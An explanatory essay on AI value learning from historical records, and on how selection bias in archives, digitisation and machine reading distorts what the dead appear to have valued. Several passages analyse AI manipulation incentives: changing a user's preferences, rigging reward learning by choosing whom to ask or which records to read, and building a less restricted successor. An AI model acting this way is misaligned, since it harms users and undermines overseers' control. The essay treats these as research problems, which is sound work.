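# Selection bias in learning human values from historical records

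## Why learn values from the dead?

Value learning is the part of AI safety research that tries to have AI systems infer what people want from evidence about them, because nobody knows how to specify it in advance. The evidence usually comes from living people: what they choose, how they rate the system's behaviour, and what they say when asked. Some writers have proposed learning from people of the past instead, because an AI system can't persuade the dead to want something easier to provide. This approach can only use the records that survive. Some people left letters, wills or biographies, while others left almost nothing. If the chance of leaving a record is related to what a person valued, anyone who learns from the records will misjudge what people of the past valued, an error statisticians call selection bias.

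Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made the proposal in a few lines of *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom, a philosopher, argues that machines far more capable than people may follow soon after machines as capable as people, and that giving them a sense of morality will be very hard. Davis disagreed with the second claim. He wrote that a machine that could manipulate people would already need a good understanding of what people consider moral, and he found it hard to see what would then stop engineers from making it comply. He suggested that the designers name a collection of admirable people who are now dead, whom the AI would know all about from reading their biographies on the web, and give it one instruction: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved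 of."

Davis explains in a parenthesis that he chooses dead people because Bostrom would predict that the AI would manipulate the preferences of living ones. The rest of his proposal would work no better or worse with living people.

He claims three advantages for the rule: it parallels one of the ways people get their own moral sense, it is easy to explain, and its comparatively solid grounding makes it unlikely to have what he calls a counterintuitive fixed point. He doesn't explain the phrase. A fixed point is a state that a process keeps reproducing once it gets there. The worry is presumably that an AI would change what people want, treat the changed wants as its instructions, and end up in a state that nobody would have chosen at the start.

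Davis wrote that the rule was not a contribution to moral philosophy, that he did not propose it for everyday decisions, and that no machine could follow it until AI systems had very powerful understanding. He thought it would serve as a minimal standard, because an AI that followed it would not exterminate or enslave us. He added that he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself.

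Davis's mention of 1700 is awkward for his argument, because the Atlantic slave trade was lawful and growing then, and plenty of people whom their contemporaries admired had no serious objection to it. A rule based on their disapproval would therefore rule out extermination more firmly than enslavement. Davis could answer that the designers would choose better people, but then much of the safety would come from that choice, which living people make by present-day standards.

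A *record* is any surviving trace of what a past person said, chose or did, whether or not that person wrote it, so a biography is a record of its subject. A *fixed corpus* is a body of records, closed at some date, from which an AI is meant to learn values. The *target population* is the people whose values the corpus is meant to represent, which ranges from a hand-picked few in Davis's version to everyone who lived before the closing date in the widest version. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another. A *value* is a lasting standard by which a person judges options, and it shows in many preferences. Biographies mostly contain preferences about events in their subjects' own lives. The AI has to infer values from those preferences, then use the values to infer preferences about things that only an AI might do.

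Davis does not set his reasoning out in steps. Stretched from a few admirable people to the past at large, it runs like this:

1. An AI that learns values from people it can influence may gain by changing those people.
2. Nobody can change the people of the past.
3. The records of past people represent them.
4. Those records settle what the people would want in cases they never met.

So the AI should learn its values from the records.

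### What an AI gains by changing people

The *manipulation incentive* is the gain an AI can make by changing the preferences it is meant to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes it. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, the system takes an action at each step, the world changes in response, and a reward function scores the result. The system looks for the policy, or way of acting, with the highest expected total score. A single reward function represents what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues replace this function with a separate one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same action can then earn different scores depending on which state's reward function is used.

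Carroll and colleagues' main example is a man called Bob. At each step, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state or leaves him in it. Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. He scores doing nothing at +10 in his natural state and −100 as a conspiracy theorist, based on a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

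The outcome depends on whose scores the AI collects. If at each step it collects the score Bob gives in his current state, the first dose of conspiracy theory scores −100 and every later dose scores 100, while leaving him alone scores 10 per step. Giving him conspiracy theories therefore has the higher running total from the third step on.

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories, scored by Bob as he is at each step | Show conspiracy theories, scored throughout by Bob as he was at the start |
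|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

An AI that plans three or more steps ahead therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one, despite his initial objection and even if nobody designed the AI to be malicious. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximise clicks pursue the same objective, since a click reflects what the user approves of at that moment. Scoring every step by Bob's final values is worse, because the AI then needs to plan only one step ahead to favour converting him, as the converted Bob gives his own conversion +100. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between this second objective and the standard practice of training chatbots on ratings people give afterwards.

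They also prove a general result for cases with two states of mind and a one-way change between them. If some policy can get a higher long-run average score after the change than any policy can get without it, then a system that adds up moment-by-moment scores over a long enough period has an incentive to cause the change. Planning over a shorter period helps with Bob but not in general, because some influence raises the score immediately. For example, clickbait gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

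So premise 1 holds as a claim about incentives under particular scoring methods. Whether a given AI would discover the manipulation, or be good at it, is a separate question. Some influence is also welcome, as when people go to teachers and therapists to have their minds changed.

### Judging by earlier preferences

Scoring everything by Bob's initial views, as in the last column of the table, removes the problem. The AI can't change those views, so it gains nothing by converting him and leaves him alone. Davis wanted to use the views of the dead for the same reason. But Carroll and colleagues found that scoring by initial views can go wrong too.

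If Bob has already been converted when the AI starts, his initial preferences favour conspiracy theories, and the AI's best policy is to keep supplying them. If he somehow drifts back to his natural state and wants the theories to stop, the AI overrides him and converts him again, because its policy is optimised for his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, adapting a term that other writers use for whole societies in which advanced AI has frozen one set of values in place. In a milder case, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a patient, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Asking people again from time to time may not help, since someone whose preferences the system has held in place may simply repeat them.

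Using a fixed corpus applies the same kind of scoring to a whole society, with the corpus's closing date in place of the first day. Parents, priests, employers and censors had influenced the people in it all their lives. Premise 2 is only that nobody can manipulate them any further. An AI faithful to the corpus would still preserve the effects of earlier manipulation, just as it preserves the beliefs of a Bob who started out converted. Davis can tolerate this because a minimal standard only has to get the extremes right. Lock-in is a much larger problem for anyone who wants an AI to take its values generally from the past, because the AI would ignore later generations' changes of mind.

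Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although the life would not make him happy. An AI that scores outcomes by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and encourages him to continue, even though he turns out to dislike it, at −10 a step. Using a fixed judge removes the AI's reason to change the judge, but leaves it reasons to change people for other ends. If the dead are the judges, the living are not, and the AI may treat their minds as one more thing to arrange. For example, an AI told to bring about whatever the devout villagers of 1650 would most have approved of has a reason to convert their descendants. Davis's rule mostly avoids this problem because it only forbids things, so an AI that does nothing complies with it unless the dead would have seriously disapproved of standing by.

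Immunity to manipulation also doesn't show that the earlier preferences should take priority. In a companion to the Bob example, an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. She resents the nudges until she gets going, and then is glad of them. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet it is easy to side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana. Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematical structure alone may therefore not identify the right choice. They compare eight ways of deciding whose scores count, and conclude that each either encourages influence that people would object to or is so cautious that it often rules out every policy except doing nothing. Taking the standard from the dead is closest to the option they call privileged reward, in which the designers choose one reward function as correct and judge everything by it. They don't object to this if the designers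 choose well, but they think that is difficult in complex settings.

### What it takes to fix the target

Premise 2 is true of the people themselves, since nobody can change what a woman who died in 1820 thought. But the AI's target also has to stay fixed, and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) provides a test for that. It calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* when facts about the world that the learner cannot affect determine the right reward function, or the probability of each candidate, and the learner's actions only help it discover those facts. All the learner's conclusions about values then follow from its conclusions about the world.

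Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the test with a child who is deciding between banking and medicine and takes the first answer from either parent as final. Banking is easier to do well in and gives a reward of 10, against 1 for medicine. If the parents agree but the child doesn't know which career they favor, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process what they call riggable. They also simulated a learner whose parents would both have said "doctor". It avoided asking either of them, because until it asked it could treat the two careers as equally likely to be right, and it went for banking. It earned 4.9 by its own accounting, but −0.1 by the correct reward.

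Both failures carry over to archives. If an AI treats the first collection it reads as settling what the dead valued, and the merchants' diaries disagree with the ministers' sermons, it can choose its values by choosing which to read first. If a prohibition binds the AI only once it has read the evidence for it, the AI has a reason to leave some boxes of records unopened. To avoid both failures, the designers have to make the target what the people valued, and treat the records only as evidence of it.

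Another example from Armstrong and colleagues, involving a sealed envelope, shows that an AI's target can be uninfluenceable even if the person who set it is still alive. If the AI is told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence the target, provided it properly obeys. If it is told to maximise what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. If it is told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the AI on, the target is uninfluenceable again, because writing its own note gives it no information about what the envelope would have contained.

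*Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a forum post replying to the review, also argues that being dead is irrelevant, since the designers could equally well specify what a person alive in 2015 would have seriously disapproved of. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, calls the use of the dead an interesting idea. It adds that Bostrom endorses a general version of this idea, since he holds that the thing an AI learns its values from must be "an object at a particular time".

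If what matters is the date of the records, designers could collect them from a representative sample of people alive now and then close the corpus. Nobody can choose such a sample for 1700. The dead still have one practical advantage because they give no new testimony. A woman asked in 2030 what she would have disapproved of in 2015 would answer from her views in 2030, which an AI may have been influencing for years. Her answers would have to go into the corpus before that influence began.

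The wording of the goal matters as much as the date. If the designers define the admirable people as the people described in certain books, the AI can change its instructions by rewriting the books, and the web biographies that Davis had in mind are easier to alter than most. The designers can avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the people who once lived. An AI with that goal gains nothing by forging a page, because it would only spoil its own evidence. If anything, it has a reason to protect the archive. But such a goal is hard to specify. Armstrong and colleagues admit that even a process as simple as asking a parent requires definitions of "asking" and "parent", and they leave that problem aside.

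Living people also have to get the records into a form that an AI can use. They decide which collections to scan, guess at bad handwriting, translate, and explain what a word such as "honour" meant in a letter of 1650. If the designers train the AI to match historians' verdicts on what the dead would have disapproved of, those verdicts become the training target, and the historians are as open to persuasion as Bob. Even without such training, an AI that helps with the cataloguing or recommends which boxes to open next influences what goes into the corpus.

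Premise 2 therefore holds only in a narrower form. The AI cannot influence the dead, but its target is equally safe only if the goal refers to those people and nobody whom the AI can influence has the final say on what they thought. Closing the corpus before the AI has anything to do with it would do much to ensure this, but mistakes would then be hard to correct safely. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must settle a great deal rigorously in advance. If they discovered years later that they had left out nearly all the women, they would have to accept the gap or reopen the process to people whom the AI can influence.

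### Knowing what the dead wanted and acting on it

MIRI's main objection is to a step Davis takes before he turns to the dead, from an AI that understands human morality to an AI that follows it. An AI could understand morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. Somebody therefore has to make the AI act on what the dead thought, and MIRI sees a problem with doing so either early or late. If Gandhi is the exemplar, programmers who write the instruction before the AI exists must define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves, and could easily get them wrong. If they wait until the AI can work out what the words mean, they need a simpler safeguard already in place, because otherwise they cannot tell whether its answer is honest. MIRI adds that the approach may have loopholes that are not obvious, and that it may be too complicated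 to implement without an advanced AI's help. In that case it would have to be combined with methods for keeping an AI open to correction and stable while it modifies itself.

*Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* describes a possible loophole in a simpler rule, that an AI should do nothing it considers immoral. The AI could design a second AI with slightly weaker restrictions, which many people might call foolish but not immoral. Davis's word, "disapproved", may be broad enough to cover foolishness, but people who had never heard of AI might not have *seriously* disapproved of a design decision.

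The post is more favorable to the actual proposal, calling it pretty good. But it warns that the rule may be too weak, since an AI forbidden to take over the world might still let a less scrupulous rival do so. It adds that an AI may find it harder to work out what the dead would have wanted than to, say, take over an economy, in which case it would gain the dangerous ability before the safeguard was in place. The designers would also have to choose the right people, combine their opinions, and extend those opinions to matters the people had never considered.

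Premises 3 and 4 cover that remaining work, and the fact that an AI cannot influence the dead has no bearing on either. It stops the AI from pushing the conclusions in a convenient direction, but a corpus that was already lopsided when it closed can still skew them. Davis could take premise 3 for granted because he had in mind admirable people with biographies on the web. If the target population is everyone who lived before some date, most of its members have no biography. Davis already relies on premise 4 when he writes "would have", since people who died before anyone imagined a superintelligent machine left no opinion on what one should be allowed to do.

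## How lives become records, and who drops out

Most people of the past have no biography, so premise 3 depends on more ordinary records such as letters, wills, account books and newspapers. For an AI to learn anything from a woman who died in 1700, somebody had to write down something she said or did. Somebody had to keep the paper, and it had to escape fire, damp and reuse as wrapping. Then an archivist had to list it, a library or a company had to scan it, and software had to turn the scan into text and interpret it. Most lives drop out at one of these stages, and some kinds of people do so much more often than others.

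### Trouillot's four moments

In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot identified four moments when silences enter history: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when they decide in hindsight what mattered. He treats a silence as something people produce, not merely as a gap. His examples come from Caribbean slavery and the Haitian Revolution of 1791 to 1804, in which enslaved people overthrew French rule in Saint-Domingue and founded Haiti.

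Trouillot's example of how sources are made is the plantation ledger. Caribbean plantation records under-report births because many babies died, and planters or overseers often waited to enter a child until it had survived past a certain age. It was more practical to leave a baby out and add it later. They weren't hiding births, which mattered to them because the children of enslaved women were future labour. Trouillot argues that slavery and racism provided the setting for the omission, but that the logic of bookkeeping produced it. A historian who looks only for prejudiced or careless clerks will therefore miss such gaps.

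Trouillot shows how sources and archives together favour some people through the case of Colonel Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an enslaved man born in Africa, probably in the Congo, who commanded rebels from the first months of the uprising. In 1802, after the best-known black generals had gone over to the French, Sans Souci led a guerrilla war that forced both sides to change their tactics. The French commander reported losing 400 men in one day of an offensive against him. Yet the papers preserved by the next French commander, General Rochambeau, contain only one entry on Sans Souci, compared with eleven on Henry Christophe, the black general who later became king of northern Haiti, and more than fifty on Fressinet, a French general whom Trouillot considers a fairly minor figure in the campaign. Counting entries is a crude measure, but importance in the war can't explain a ratio of fifty to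 one, and neither can victory, since the French lost.

The moment of retrieval affected Sans Souci too. His rank, his African origins and his early role in the uprising had been in print for generations, but historians made little use of them until the 1980s, and often left out even his first name. Trouillot needed no new documents to tell the colonel's story. An AI that read the whole published record could therefore do better than most historians. But if it weighted people by how often the records mention them, it would reproduce the fifty-to-one ratio.

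Hindsight obscured Sans Souci further. Christophe's soldiers killed him at a meeting to which Christophe had invited him. About ten years later Christophe built his favourite palace very near the spot and named it Sans Souci, and the name now brings to mind the building. Trouillot thinks the king was probably performing a ritual to absorb his old enemy. Several foreign writers instead traced the name to Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam, and educated Haitians preferred not to dwell on an episode in which the heroes of the revolution fought other former slaves. Davis's rule is especially vulnerable to this kind of silence, because people write biographies only of those who seemed important to somebody.

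### Who writes anything down

Who makes records depends largely on literacy. The main evidence for literacy in England before the nineteenth century is whether people signed documents with their names or a mark. The historian David Cressy estimates that roughly 30% of men and 10% of women could sign their names in the 1640s. Occupation mattered as much as sex. In the diocese of Norwich between 1580 and 1700, nearly all the gentlemen in his sample signed, compared with about 15% of the labourers. Roger Schofield used marriage registers, which couples had to sign or mark from 1754, and found that about 60% of men and just under 40% of women could sign at that date.

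Signatures can both understate and overstate literacy. Schools usually taught reading before writing, and many children, especially girls, left before they learned to write, so signatures miss many people who could read a Bible or a ballad. Other people learned to write only their names. For an AI learning what people valued, the important skill is writing down an opinion, and signatures probably overstate how many people could do that. Sending a letter also required time, paper and a correspondent who could read it.

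Wills are among the most common documents in which people who were not famous stated what they wanted, but the poor were less likely to leave one. A labourer with a few tools and a change of clothes had little reason to pay for a will, and his estate might never come before a probate court, which dealt with the property of the dead. Marriage mattered too, because until the late nineteenth century a wife in England generally could not dispose of property by will without her husband's consent. A collection of wills therefore contains many propertied men and a fair number of widows, but few wives. An AI that learned from it how women wanted to treat their children and neighbours would mostly be learning about widows.

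In *Whose news?*, a study of digitised British newspapers, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) point out that the nineteenth-century press had strong commercial reasons to reflect the outlook of the propertied classes. Few papers specifically addressed working-class readers, although the working class made up a large majority of the population. Even if libraries scanned every newspaper printed, the collection would represent newspaper owners, editors and advertisers better than the general population of Victorian Britain.

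People whose culture is mainly oral can drop out entirely at this stage, however much they remember. Trouillot describes peasants who guide visitors around the ruined palace in Haiti. Their accounts of the building, the king's cruelty and his pride closely match the written ones on most points, so oral tradition isn't necessarily unreliable. But it enters a corpus of text only if somebody writes it down, often in another language. Participants in the revolution wrote nearly all their letters, proclamations and memoirs in French. When Trouillot was writing, most Haitians could not read and spoke only Haitian Creole. He says his own 1977 book was the first full-length history in that language.

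Oral material that gets written down can change how people interpret everything else. Trouillot reads the name of Christophe's palace in light of a story from Dahomey, a West African kingdom, about a conqueror who killed a ruler named Da, put the body under the foundations of a new palace and named the place after him. Christophe had soldiers from Dahomey and probably knew the story. A reader who has only the European sources sees the name as an imitation of Potsdam. Outsiders may also record oral material inaccurately, a problem that affects court records and interviews too.

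### What survives

Once a record exists, it has to last. In *Forgotten Books* (2022), Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues estimated how much medieval fiction has been lost. They distinguished works (stories) from documents (handwritten copies of them). A work is lost only when every copy is lost. Across six European languages, they found 799 heroic and chivalric works, such as the romances about King Arthur, in 3,648 surviving documents.

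To estimate what is missing, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has failed to spot. Each work is treated like a species, and each surviving copy like a sighting. If many works survive in only one copy, then many others probably survive in none. The estimator, called Chao1, uses the number of works with exactly one surviving copy, *f*₁, and the number with exactly two, *f*₂. For a sample of this size, the number of lost works is at least approximately

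*f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂) = 326² / (2 × 143) ≈ 372.

Adding these to the 799 known works gives a total of about 1,170, so roughly 68% of the works survive (95% interval: 63% to 74%). An extension of the method gives about 40,600 original documents, of which 9% survive (95% interval: 7.5% to 10.7%). Chao1 gives a minimum for what is missing, so the true losses may be greater.

| Language | Works known today | Estimated share of works surviving | Estimated share of documents surviving |
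|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 188 | 81% | 19% |
| German | 128 | 79% | 15% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 77% | 17% |
| French | 222 | 54% | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 49% | 8% |
| English | 69 | 39% | 5% |
| All six | 799 | 68% | 9% |

An AI that learned medieval ideas of honour from surviving medieval stories would have about four-fifths of the Irish ones and two-fifths of the English ones. Kestemont and colleagues attribute part of the variation in survival to how evenly copyists spread their work across different stories. Irish and Icelandic copyists produced similar numbers of copies of many different works. French literature had more works than any of the others, but many existed in very few copies, so losing a few books could remove a story for good.

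The number of copies matters for values because people copied what they, or whoever was paying, wanted to read. Suppose each copy had an independent 9% chance of surviving. A story would then have a 9% chance of reaching us if it existed in one copy, 61% with ten copies, and 99% with fifty. Real losses are not independent, since one library fire can destroy many books, but more copies still improve a story's chances. So nearly everything a society copied most survives, while an unpopular opinion in a single notebook is usually lost. The estimator gives the number of lost works but not their contents, so we can't use it to learn whether they praised mercy more than revenge.

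Expensive manuscripts were also more likely to survive. Earlier research on the Holy Roman Empire, which Kestemont and colleagues cite, estimated that about 7% of ordinary manuscripts and about 20% of higher-end ones survived. Those figures come from checking which books in medieval library catalogues still exist. The catalogues are few, describe relatively protected collections, and often omit cheaper books. The survival rate for unlisted cheap books may well have been lower than 7%.

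Parchment is tough, so people cut up old books, even expensive ones, to make tailors' measures, small boxes and strips for strengthening the spines of newer books. One fragment of *Strengleikar*, a collection of Norse tales, survived because somebody used it to stiffen a bishop's mitre, which had nothing to do with what anyone thought of the story. Some records survive or are lost at this stage through luck of this kind. Luck makes a corpus smaller but doesn't bias it unless some people's records had more chances to survive than others.

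Readers threw most newspapers away, so their survival depended on institutions. According to *Accessing Newspaper Data in the UK*, a guide to the collections, the British Library did not collect newspapers systematically until well into the nineteenth century. Its holdings from before 1800 are therefore much smaller and less complete. An AI comparing the press of 1750 with that of 1850 would be using papers that survived by chance for the earlier year and papers a library had chosen to keep for the later one.

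### What gets listed

Kestemont and colleagues distinguish documents that no longer exist from surviving documents that nobody has recovered, for example because a library has catalogued its holdings poorly. The second group may still turn up, but the distinction hardly matters for a fixed corpus, which lacks both destroyed manuscripts and those found after its closing date.

What a catalogue includes also depends on its compiler's judgment. Charles Mitchell published the *Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide to British newspapers for advertisers, first in 1846 and then every year from 1856. The Post Office came to treat it as the authoritative list. But Mitchell left out several papers published by the suffragettes, who campaigned for votes for women. The British Newspaper Archive, the largest digital collection of British papers, now includes them as newspapers. Anyone who took the directory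 as a complete account of the press would miss some of the women who objected most strongly to how their society treated them.

How newspapers are listed can also affect later stages, such as digitisation. Beelen and colleagues found that newspapers with no stated political allegiance in the directories were less likely to have reached the digital archive. The British Library's catalogue often has little information about these newspapers. This is only a correlation, and obscure newspapers may be both harder to describe and less attractive to scan. Still, researchers can't treat the catalogue as a neutral list from which newspapers were sampled for digitisation.

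### What gets scanned

Beelen and colleagues used Mitchell's directories, despite their gaps, to measure how the digitised press differs from the press as a whole. They matched papers in the British Newspaper Archive with the directories' entries on politics, price and place of publication. In 2021 the archive held about 1,600 titles from 1780 to 1920, with close to 150 billion words. These were about 20% of the titles once printed in Britain. The share fell almost continuously from about 1860, because publishers launched so many new papers that the total grew faster than the number in the archive. It was also lower for London than for the provinces.

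The missing 80% differs politically from the papers in the archive. Liberal papers' share of the archive is roughly 10 percentage points higher than their share of the press for almost the whole period. Conservative papers are also overrepresented, but by less. Neutral and Independent papers are underrepresented at different times in the century, usually by about 5 points. These gaps are moderate, but the comparison counts titles and doesn't account for how many issues each paper printed or how many people read it, so the skew in the text itself could be larger or smaller.

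A newspaper's politics affected what it wrote about. Beelen and colleagues looked for the words that most distinguished each group of papers. Conservative papers stood out for words associated with the Church of England and the upper classes, such as "diocese" and "gentry", and Liberal ones for "chapel", "miners" and "temperance", the campaign against alcohol. Neutral papers stood out for words about sport. Someone who used the raw archive to estimate how much Victorians cared about drink would therefore give the campaigners extra weight. However, counting words doesn't distinguish a paper that approved of temperance from one that kept mocking it.

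The mix of papers also changes over time, which can look like people changing their minds. In *Contextualizing Victorian Newspapers*, an earlier study of two English counties, Beelen, Ahnert and colleagues (2020) plotted the number of words in digitised papers circulating in Dorset. A shift from Conservative to Liberal papers appeared only when they added the directory's political labels. An AI that saw the language of Dorset growing more Liberal could not tell from the text alone whether people there had changed their views or the archive had different papers for the later years. Some perspectives, such as Catholic ones, were absent altogether in the same study.

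Some of this reflects why people scanned the newspapers. The first large British projects were publicly funded and served academic researchers. *Whose news?* attributes the early preference for party papers to the curators' sensible wish for serious newspapers with long runs from different regions. According to *UK Newspaper Data*, the first two phases covered 49 and 22 titles from about 40 cities, with Ireland under-represented although it was then part of the United Kingdom. Later, a family-history company, Findmypast, took over much of the work, and its customers wanted local news about their ancestors. The preference for Neutral papers rose steeply after about a third of the collection had gone online. The closing date of a corpus therefore matters even when all its texts are more than a century old. An AI trained on the scans available in 2009 would have learned from a rather different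 selection of Victorian newspapers than one trained on those available in 2021.

More scanning has reduced the political skew overall, but how much depends on what the archive ought to look like. A collection with no Radical papers could count as nearly unbiased if the archive should match the press in proportion, because there were so few, but their absence is a serious fault if every major political position should have equal space. Beelen and colleagues calculate the skew under both standards and one in between, and get different accounts of whether the archive has improved over time.

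### What a machine can read

Software has to turn each scanned page into characters, a step called optical character recognition, before anyone can search or learn from the text. Beelen and colleagues noticed more errors from this step in cheap newspapers than in expensive ones, and more in Liberal and Neutral papers than in Conservative and Independent ones. They suspect that paper and ink quality explains part of the difference. The archive therefore over-represents Liberal papers but transcribes them less accurately. These two biases might partly cancel in a simple word count, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel in general. A cheap paper that favoured neither party could be both under-represented in the archive and poorly transcribed.

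A model trained mostly on modern writing can misinterpret even a perfectly transcribed text. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, found that a text classifier became less accurate as they rewrote the same kind of text in older styles. In a second exercise, a frontier language model's interpretation of seventeenth-century sources diverged from a careful human reading. They add that language models tend to project modern ideas onto the past, and that telling a model to adopt the period's outlook only partly helps, because the model imitates that outlook using modern knowledge.

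Reading modern ideas into old words is worse for value learning than random misreading, because it would make the people of 1650 seem to agree with us rather than just blur their values. The designers might find that agreement reassuring and stop checking. The errors would also grow with the age and difficulty of the text, so two centuries could appear to differ in their values partly because the machine reads texts from one of them more accurately.

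Johansen and colleagues also show how a fairly accurate program can distort a result about women. They took 1920 tax records for 3,271 people in Stockholm, which give each person's name, income and sex. They then hid the sex and had a simple program, trained on 2,000 Scandinavian names, guess it. The program was right 81% of the time. It rarely mistook a man for a woman, but it mistook 32.8% of the women for men.

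When people are grouped by their true sex, women's typical income is about 44% of men's. With the program's guesses, it is about 49%, because the program counts many low-paid women as men, which lowers the men's figure. A reader who saw only the program's accuracy would have little warning of this, since accuracy doesn't show which people were misclassified. The Stockholm women's records were all still in the archive, but the program classified a third of the women as men.

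Researchers can correct errors of this kind by having experts label a random sample of the records by hand and comparing those labels with the machine's. To estimate an average, for instance, they subtract the machine's average error in the sample from its average for the whole collection. In the Stockholm case, Johansen and colleagues used the true sex of 326 people chosen at random. The correction brought the figure back to about 44%, with a margin of error 36% narrower than the 326 people alone would have given. The sample must be random, or drawn with known probabilities, because easy documents picked for convenience can have different errors from the rest.

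The remedy works only if there is a correct answer that an expert can find. Experts can usually identify a person's sex from a tax register, and they can often agree on whether a letter mentions debt. It is harder to establish what the letter's writer meant by "honour", and if the experts are wrong, the correction will shift the machine's results towards their mistake. The experts also draw their sample from records that people made, kept, listed and scanned, so even a perfect correction gives an accurate reading only of the people in those records.

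### How moderate gaps multiply

The following example and its numbers are invented. It compares how likely an English gentleman and a labouring woman of the same generation each are to leave at least one personal statement that a machine can read correctly today. Each percentage is the chance of passing a stage for someone whose statement has passed all the earlier ones, so multiplying the percentages gives the chance of passing every stage.

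| Stage | Gentleman's chance | Labouring woman's chance | Left of 10,000 gentlemen | Left of 10,000 labouring women | Gentleman's advantage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody writes it down | 90% | 45% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 2.0 times |
| Somebody keeps it | 60% | 30% | 5,400 | 1,350 | 4.0 times |
| It survives | 40% | 25% | 2,160 | 338 | 6.4 times |
| An archive lists it | 80% | 50% | 1,728 | 169 | 10.2 times |
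| Somebody scans it | 30% | 20% | 518 | 34 | 15.4 times |
| A machine reads it correctly | 90% | 75% | 467 | 25 | 18.4 times |

The gentleman is at most twice as likely as the labouring woman to pass any one stage, yet he ends up 18 times as likely to reach the corpus. If the country had 20 labouring women for every gentleman, then 1,000 gentlemen would leave about 47 readable statements and 20,000 labouring women about 51. Gentlemen would make up under 5% of this population but leave nearly half of the readable statements. How much that would mislead an AI depends on the topic and on how much the two groups' views differed.

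Fixing one stage closes at most part of the gap. If a library scanned every listed document, the woman would be five times as likely to reach the corpus as before. But the gentleman's chances would also rise, and his advantage would fall only from 18 times to about 12, because most of it arose before the scanning stage. For a woman who could not write and whom nobody else wrote about, the first percentage is zero, so no improvement at the later stages would bring her into the corpus.

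## When selective records misstate what people valued

An unrepresentative corpus misleads only if leaving a record is related to the value in question. In the invented example, gentlemen were far more likely than labouring women to appear in the corpus. If nine in ten of each group thought that children should support their parents in old age, a corpus written mostly by gentlemen would still accurately reflect both groups' views. The same corpus could be badly misleading on whether labourers should be free to hunt deer, because gentlemen had an interest in keeping the deer for themselves.

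### The size of the error

The relationship is exact. Take one question, such as whether people approved of lending money at interest. Let *Y* be a person's answer, scored 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. Let *R* be 1 if the person left a readable record of that answer and 0 if not. The average of *Y* over everyone is the approval rate in the target population. The average over the people with *R* = 1 is the approval rate an AI would find in the corpus. The gap between them follows in three steps:

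1. *R* × *Y* is zero for anyone who left no record. The average answer in the corpus is therefore the average of *R* × *Y* over the whole population, divided by P(*R*), the share of the population who left a record.
2. The covariance of *R* and *Y* measures how far they rise and fall together. By definition, it is the average of *R* × *Y* minus P(*R*) times the population's average answer.
3. Dividing the covariance by P(*R*) therefore gives the corpus average minus the population average:

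recorded mean − population mean = Cov(*R*, *Y*) / P(*R*)

For example, suppose 50 of a village's 100 people approve, ten villagers leave records, and eight of those ten approve. The average of *R* × *Y* is 0.08, and P(*R*) times the population average is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The covariance is therefore 0.03, and dividing it by 0.1 gives an error of 0.3, which is the gap between 80% approval in the records and 50% in the village. If only five of the ten had approved, the covariance and the error would both be zero, even though 90 villagers would still be missing from the records.

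The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the same error into three factors:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

*f* is the share of the population who left a record, or P(*R*). The standard deviation of *Y*, *σ*, measures how much people differ on the question. Meng calls *ρ*, the correlation between *R* and *Y*, the data defect correlation, and it runs from −1 to 1. His version follows from the first because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). In the village, the factors 0.2, 3 and 0.5 again multiply to 0.3.

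Meng stresses that this is only algebra, so it holds regardless of how people got into the records. But it requires the recorded answers to be true. A tenant who wrote what his landlord wanted to read adds a different kind of error.

### How many people a corpus is worth

Suppose 1% of a population left records and the correlation is 0.05, which sounds negligible. The middle factor is √(0.99 / 0.01), or about 9.95, so the error is about half a standard deviation. A random sample of four people would typically be wrong by the same amount, because the typical error of a random sample is *σ* divided by the square root of its size. Meng calls this number the effective sample size, and it is approximately

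(*f* / (1 − *f*)) × (1 / *ρ*²) = (0.01 / 0.99) × 400 ≈ 4.

In a population of ten million, the corpus would contain the opinions of 100,000 people but be only as informative as a random sample of four. The number of pages each person left would not change this.

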